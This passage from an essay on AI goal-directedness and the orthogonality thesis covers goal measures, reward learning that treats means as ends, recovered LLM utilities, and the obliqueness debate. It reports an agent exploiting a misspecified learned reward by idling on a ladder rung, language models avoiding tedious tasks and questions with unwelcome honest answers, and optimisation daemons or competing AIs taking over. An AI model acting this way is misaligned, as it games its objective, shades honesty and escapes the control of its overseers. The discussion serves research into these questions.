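In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and chooses a direction. If it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best goal-based prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69.

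A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because MEG measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, whether it achieves the goal or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative score to agents that do worse than random, which would again assume that agents tend to succeed at their goals.

The score also depends on which variables the researcher considers. Any agent that never acts randomly gets the highest possible score for the goal of taking the actions it takes, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. If the researcher leaves out the cheese, a mouse that is strongly driven to reach it may appear to have no goal.

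### Mistaking means for ends

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect its target only through intermediate variables, it looks at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. For example, an agent that cares about next week must also look as though it cares about tomorrow. This helps with detecting goals, but it also makes the means to a goal look like goals themselves.

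*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how harmful this confusion can be. Its example has three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward. The agent must pass through the instrumental goal to reach the terminal goal. It then returns to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can move on.

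Suppose the terminal reward is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps. Each lap takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best an agent can do. Now suppose a machine learns the reward function from a person who is pleased to reach the instrumental goal, so the machine gives that state a reward of 1 instead of −1. The machine can earn 1 per step by staying there forever, but only about 0.21 per step by doing laps. It therefore stays, and under the person's actual reward function it gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

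Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards from human choices can produce this error. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and consider what each step will lead to. Given enough comparisons linking all the states, the method learns their value function plus a constant and treats it as their reward function. In an earlier experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung.

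A helper could easily make the same mistake with Taylor's three-state agent. V(start) and V(right) are both 5, so a helper that treated these values as rewards would have no reason to let the agent leave start. To avoid this, the helper needs to know which states lead to which, as well as the values.

### Utilities recovered from language models

Language models have no explicit table of utilities to inspect, so Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to recover utility functions from the models' stated preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness in the answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to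 B, B to C and C to A.

One of their tests is close to Taylor's value-function model. They wrote 20 scenarios in which either of two starting situations could lead to either of two endings. For example, if the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a start with a 70 percent chance of the good ending should be worth 7, and a start with a 20 percent chance should be worth 2. More capable models came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the models' answers reflected learned relationships between causes and effects.

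These were mostly stated preferences, with nothing at stake. When the questions called for free-form answers, the largest models chose the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60 percent of the time. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on the one they chose. Among tasks with similar output lengths, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

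The study could also help with Taylor's third step, comparing agents of equal intelligence. The 20 models ranked types of question quite similarly, with a median correlation of about 0.79. For kinds of professional work, correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models barely agreed. Models of similar ability tended to agree more, but differences remained. However, the study measured ability by scores on an index of standard benchmarks, not by a tendency to achieve convergent instrumental goals.

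Taylor is looking for differences that affect what agents do, and a consistent set of answers may not be enough to reveal them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4 percent of their choices in new pairs. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since work written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8 percent of comparisons. They were also not ignoring the promised outcomes, since promising a harmful one made the work worse.

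Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to infer goals and mistakes together. They had models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good, using 24 personas with different priorities. For each game, they estimated how much a model cared about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also estimated how far ahead it planned, how much it discounted the future, and how often it repeated its last move or acted at random.

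Preferences measured with 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how the models played. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others, which suggests that they captured more than a habit specific to that game. But the method works only because Abels and colleagues decided in advance which kinds of mistakes the models could make. Someone who allowed for different mistakes might infer different preferences from the same moves.

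## Are intelligence and goals independent?

If the reverse-engineering works for some architecture, differences in final goals explain why equally intelligent agents behave differently. Taylor then asks whether, across the whole architecture, some goals lead to higher intelligence scores than others.

Impatience can lower an agent's score. Suppose an agent can make 100 paperclips now, or spend ten years building a power station and then make 1,000. An agent that discounts the future by 10 percent a year values the later paperclips at 1,000 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 349, so it builds the station. An agent that discounts by 50 percent a year values them at about 1, so it takes the 100. Taylor expects very impatient agents to neglect energy and other convergent goals, so intelligence should usually increase with patience. But a maximally patient agent might waste resources on unlikely schemes to avert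 the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy will be left.

An agent that wants to die as fast as possible will also score badly, because it gives up survival and everything that depends on it. Taylor thinks Bostrom and Yudkowsky would accept such cases as exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. Finding "especially intelligent" goals, which lead to unusually high scores, would be more surprising.

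### Agents that believe in Newtonian physics

Taylor gives the example of agents that assume Newtonian physics is true and want matter arranged in particular ways. By coincidence, a few of them want arrangements that are working quantum computers, which use quantum effects to solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers can. These agents don't know what they are building, but the computers make more intelligent agents possible, and those agents build more quantum computers. The Newtonian agents that want these arrangements therefore achieve a convergent instrumental goal that the others miss.

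Taylor admits that the case is a bit weird, because the agents have to stay wrong about physics. If they could learn, the agents that wanted quantum computers all along might not keep their advantage for long. An agent that gives quantum mechanics a probability of exactly zero can never learn, because no evidence can raise that probability. But if an agent starts with odds of a million to one against quantum mechanics, and each experiment's result is ten times as likely if quantum mechanics is true, six experiments bring the odds to even and nine bring them to a thousand to one in favour. A paperclip maximiser would then build quantum computers too, because faster computation would help it design factories. The agents that always wanted these machines would keep only their head start, and might even fall behind if they didn't put their quantum computers to use.

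The example can also work without a permanent error. Agents that like varied, "interesting" arrangements of matter are more likely to stumble on unfamiliar physics than agents that like rows of identical paperclips. Yudkowsky's general answer to such arguments is that a paperclip maximiser doesn't need to value curiosity for its own sake, because it can see as well as we can that research will produce useful knowledge. Anyone who thinks it should explore more is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips, and a sufficiently capable paperclip maximiser would know that too. This is convincing when an agent can estimate what research is worth. It is less convincing for discoveries that no one has reason to expect, since an agent that explores for fun will sometimes find things that an agent relying on careful calculation would have missed.

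### What counts as a random goal?

To call a goal especially intelligent, we have to compare it with most other goals, so we need a way of counting goals. Taylor points to the Bertrand paradox. If we draw a random chord (a straight line joining two points on a circle), how likely is it to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle?

- If we choose the two ends at random, the answer is 1/3, because the second end must fall in the third of the circle opposite the first.
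- If we choose the chord's distance from the centre at random, the answer is 1/2, because the distance must be less than half the radius.
- If we choose its midpoint at random, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint must fall in an inner circle with a quarter of the area.

Each method treats its own options equally, but they give different answers.

How likely a random goal is can also depend on how the options are described. Suppose a Newtonian agent lists 1,000 arrangements of matter, one of which is a working quantum computer. If a goal is chosen at random from this list, the chance that it is the quantum computer is one in 1,000. Someone who knows quantum mechanics might instead sort the arrangements into ten kinds of machine, one of which is quantum computers. If a kind is chosen at random first, the chance that the goal is a quantum computer is one in ten.

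The description also affects what an observer infers. Agents with random goals about the quantum world might build quantum computers because they are useful for many different goals. A Newtonian observer, who sees no use for the machines, might conclude that the agents strongly prefer some very specific arrangements of matter. Taylor allows that there may be a "universal agent architecture" in which no goals are especially intelligent, but expects it to be hard to find. Changing a setting that looks like a pure choice of goal may also change how capable the agent is.

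### Intelligence as a goal

Taylor connects especially intelligent goals with what Nick Land calls intelligence optimisation. Land holds that more intelligence is better than less, and that even a confused struggle towards more of it is good. Taylor sets aside whether this is right and asks which utility functions would make agents optimise for intelligence. Taylor's rough guess is that agents with especially intelligent goals will tend to intrinsically value conditions that increase intelligence in the universe.

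The post also quotes the blogger Insurrealist, who describes Land's strategy as considering all possible games and actions, then reverse-engineering the utility function that fits them best. Taylor suggests using a measure of intelligence to choose the utility function. This is a different use of reverse-engineering, because the aim is to find the goal that would give agents of a certain design the highest score, whatever goals they have now. At the junction between the depot and the side room, this method would select any goal that favours A, B or C over D. For Newtonian agents, Taylor's intuition is that it would select something like exploring varied arrangements of matter that tend to have large effects in non-Newtonian physics.

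The post doesn't recommend adopting such a goal. Taylor went a little further in a 2026 online discussion, saying that "intelligence is good" was closer to Taylor's own sense of what is good than "human intelligence is good".

### The obliqueness thesis

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor had already argued that values depend partly on intelligence, and that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same. The essay rejects both strong orthogonality and the opposite extreme, which Taylor calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor formulated the diagonality thesis after reading Land, but thinks it is false because even ideally rational agents can differ in their utility functions and in their beliefs about things no one can test.

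One argument is that agents of modest intelligence can't be VNM agents, but very intelligent agents will tend to become more like them. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. A trader can charge it a dollar for each swap until it has the fruit it started with and three dollars less. An intelligent agent has a reason to remove such cycles, so its preferences should become more consistent. Taylor concludes that strong orthogonality is false, and that even the weak form is in doubt because inconsistent values limit how intelligent an agent can be. But consistency puts few limits on what an agent values. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser can both be consistent, so the argument gives more support to the claim that the form of an agent's values depends on its intelligence than to the claim that their content does.

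Another argument uses logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. A growing collection of programs bets on the statements, a theorem prover settles the bets it can, and the market prices serve as probabilities. Undecidable statements, which the theory can neither prove nor disprove, can end up with many different probabilities, so logical induction doesn't support diagonality.

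These probabilities still change as the method runs. Suppose the market gives one undecidable statement a probability of 0.7 and another 0.4, and then the theorem prover shows that the first implies the second. The first can no longer be more probable than the second, so at least one probability must change, but the proof doesn't determine the final values. Both might settle at 0.5, or the first might fall to 0.3 while the second stays at 0.4. It is also hard to tell in advance which statements are undecidable, and therefore which beliefs will converge.

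Taylor suggests that values could change in the same way. If the theory includes a symbol for the utility of each outcome, further reasoning will revise the agent's judgements about utility too. A defender of orthogonality could instead propose an agent that stores its utility function in a separate, fixed component. Taylor answers that simple divisions of this kind tend to fail when the system has a lot of computing power. A part that searches through huge numbers of programs may find one with aims of its own, called an optimisation daemon, which then takes over. This is a reason to doubt the simplest designs, but it doesn't show that every division between beliefs and values must fail.

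Taylor also argues that learning changes an agent's ontology, the concepts it uses to describe the world and state its goals. Suppose an agent that believes in Newtonian physics wants two distant lamps to flash at the same moment. It then learns from relativity that observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether the flashes were simultaneous. To keep its goal, it must choose which observer's clock to use, and its original goal doesn't determine which. Taylor thinks paperclips similarly make most sense as a goal at around human intelligence and become a less natural category as an agent understands physics better. No one has found a satisfactory general way to translate old values into a new ontology.

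Taylor's very rough guess is that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", or almost diagonal. In statistics, the correlation between two sets of numbers is the cosine of the angle between them, once each set is shifted to have a mean of zero, so 90 degrees would mean no correlation and 3 degrees would mean a correlation of about 0.999. But no one has a single number for an agent's values, so we can't calculate an angle. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear what question the guess answers, and leaves formulating one as an open problem.

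### Differences between agents and changes within one agent

The obliqueness thesis is about how one agent's values change as it becomes more intelligent, whereas the 2025 post compares different agents, which may never change their goals. Either kind of dependence could occur without the other. Suppose every agent keeps its goal for life, but patient agents score higher than impatient ones. Goals and intelligence are then correlated across agents. Now suppose every agent switches to a new favourite object whenever it becomes more intelligent, but all objects remain equally popular at every level of intelligence. Then we can't infer anything about an agent's intelligence from its goal.

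Some of the dependence between intelligence and goals in the post follows from how Taylor measures intelligence. An agent that wants to be shut down scores close to zero even if it plans well, which would count towards its intelligence under Bostrom's definition. An agent whose goal is to increase intelligence may instead get an unfair advantage. Suppose this agent and a paperclip maximiser each gather 1,000 units of energy, and the paperclip maximiser then uses 300 to make paperclips. If the measure counts the energy an agent still controls, the first agent scores 1,000 and the paperclip maximiser scores 700, even though they were equally good at gathering energy.

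The Newtonian example doesn't depend so heavily on the definition. Whether it helps to want certain arrangements of matter depends on the laws of physics and on what the agents can find out. But the example still covers only one architecture. The weak thesis doesn't require every architecture to suit every goal, so it could be true even if some architectures have especially intelligent goals.

Taylor's measure is therefore compatible with most of the weak thesis. It allows for a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser, but not for a high-scoring agent that wants to die at once. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls the possibility claim very weak, because it is only the claim that logic and physics rule out almost no combination of intelligence and motivation. An intelligence score can't show whether the strong thesis is true, because a machine that needs extra code to keep wanting paperclips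 could score as highly as one that needs none.

A related objection, raised in the discussion of *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, is that some goals don't fit into very simple models of the world. This seems to rule out certain combinations of goals and low intelligence. For example, a thermostat can't have the goal of protecting democracy. One reply was that the strong thesis already allows for goals that are hard to compute.

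### Paid paperclips and human values

Taylor basically accepts Yudkowsky's argument about aliens who pay for paperclips, but points out that it replaces a strange value with a strange belief. The people being paid still want ordinary things and believe that paperclips will get them those things. As they became more intelligent, they would revise their beliefs about which aliens were honest and how best to make paperclips. Eventually they would also have to decide what counts as a paperclip, and their answer would depend partly on where they started and on how they reasoned.

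Yudkowsky could remove the doubts about the aliens' honesty by stipulating that they will certainly pay. But the aliens would still need a rule for counting paperclips that covers cases no one had thought of. Taylor's answer is strongest on this point, because an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake needs such a rule too.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these questions, asked what difference obliqueness makes in practice. If superintelligent systems could end up with different values, only some of which we would endorse, AI alignment seems as important as ever. Dai added that Yudkowsky and others had recognised similar complications early on. Their idea of coherent extrapolated volition, for example, was to aim for what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

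Taylor disagrees that alignment is as important as before, because people would have less influence over the outcome and any values they passed on would change in translation. Taylor thinks that aligning a superintelligence with existing human values is impossible, and that coherent extrapolated volition makes the translation sound too easy. Taylor considers it more practical to think about modest increases in intelligence and how to limit changes in values along the way.

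Dai replied that not having found a translation method so far is very weak evidence that none exists, and wanted to keep options open, perhaps by pausing AI development. Taylor doubted that any such method could be neutral. When a new ontology doesn't match the old one exactly, some distortion is unavoidable, and choosing the least bad distortion is a matter of preference. Taylor also warned that people can justify harmful attempts to control the future by pointing to a small chance that everything depends on them.

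Dai's point about importance still seems right unless values are very close to diagonal. Even partial influence matters if some of the remaining outcomes are much better than others, and Taylor accepts that obliqueness doesn't rule out existential stakes. If Taylor's guess of 3 degrees means that superintelligent systems will want almost the same things whatever people do, people have much less to influence. But no one knows how to measure the angle, so the guess can't settle the disagreement.

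### Would competition favour intelligence?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) goes further than Taylor. Its author, who writes as lumpenspace, had encouraged Taylor to read Land before Taylor wrote *The Obliqueness Thesis*. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that a superintelligence need not be kind to people. But it argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence and keep their options open will tend to win, so over time the surviving goals will tend towards increasing intelligence itself.

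One reason lumpenspace gives is that a simple goal comes to take a lot of resources to maintain. A paperclip maximiser has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, while its rivals can use those resources to grow. How much this matters depends on how much growth the maximiser loses. Suppose two populations of machines start at the same size. One doubles every year, while the paperclip maximisers lose 1 percent of their new growth to this work and multiply by 1.99. It takes about 138 years for the first population to become twice as large as the second. By then, if the first population had started as a single one-kilogram machine, it would outweigh all the stars in the Milky Way. Both populations would run out of material long before such a small loss made much difference, although a larger loss or a long struggle afterwards could still decide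 the outcome.

Taylor also suggests that a highly reflective agent would notice that its goal was an accident of training and have trouble staying attached to it. One critic answered that people know their own values are accidents of evolution and still care about them. This is a good objection, because competitive disadvantages explain why an agent might lose, but not why it would reject its own goal.

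Another critic said that the essay had misunderstood orthogonality. In the critic's view, both the weak and strong forms are about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design from scratch, and competition obviously makes some goals more common than others. Taylor replied that the essay accepts the weak form and challenges the strong one. But the critic seems right that an argument about which agents win doesn't refute a claim about how hard they are to design. That argument bears more directly on forecasts of the values that future AI systems will have.

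One AI might also defeat its rivals before competition had time to change its goal. In reply, lumpenspace argues that this AI would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and deal with surprises, and that intelligence would help with all of these. The British Empire, for example, was powerful and inventive but eventually stagnated and broke up. This shows that power doesn't guarantee stability, but empires had rivals and couldn't copy their rulers' values exactly into their successors. A paperclip maximiser could also become more intelligent to stay in control while still wanting paperclips.

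Another objection is that thinking uses energy, so competition can favour agents that are only as intelligent as they need to be. The critic who raised it imagined "locusts", simple self-copying probes that spread through space and consume everything they can use. Taylor replied that agents with different levels of intelligence would coexist, and that the winning side in a war would need some very intelligent agents for strategy. Another reader noted that humans, the species that thinks most, control most of the resources on Earth. The critic had already accepted that greater intelligence has opened up new sources of energy in the past, but expected its advantage to shrink once there were no more to find.

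Locusts would also be an awkward case for Taylor's measure. They would score very highly because they would survive, spread and gather vast amounts of energy, even though they would succeed by thinking as little as possible.
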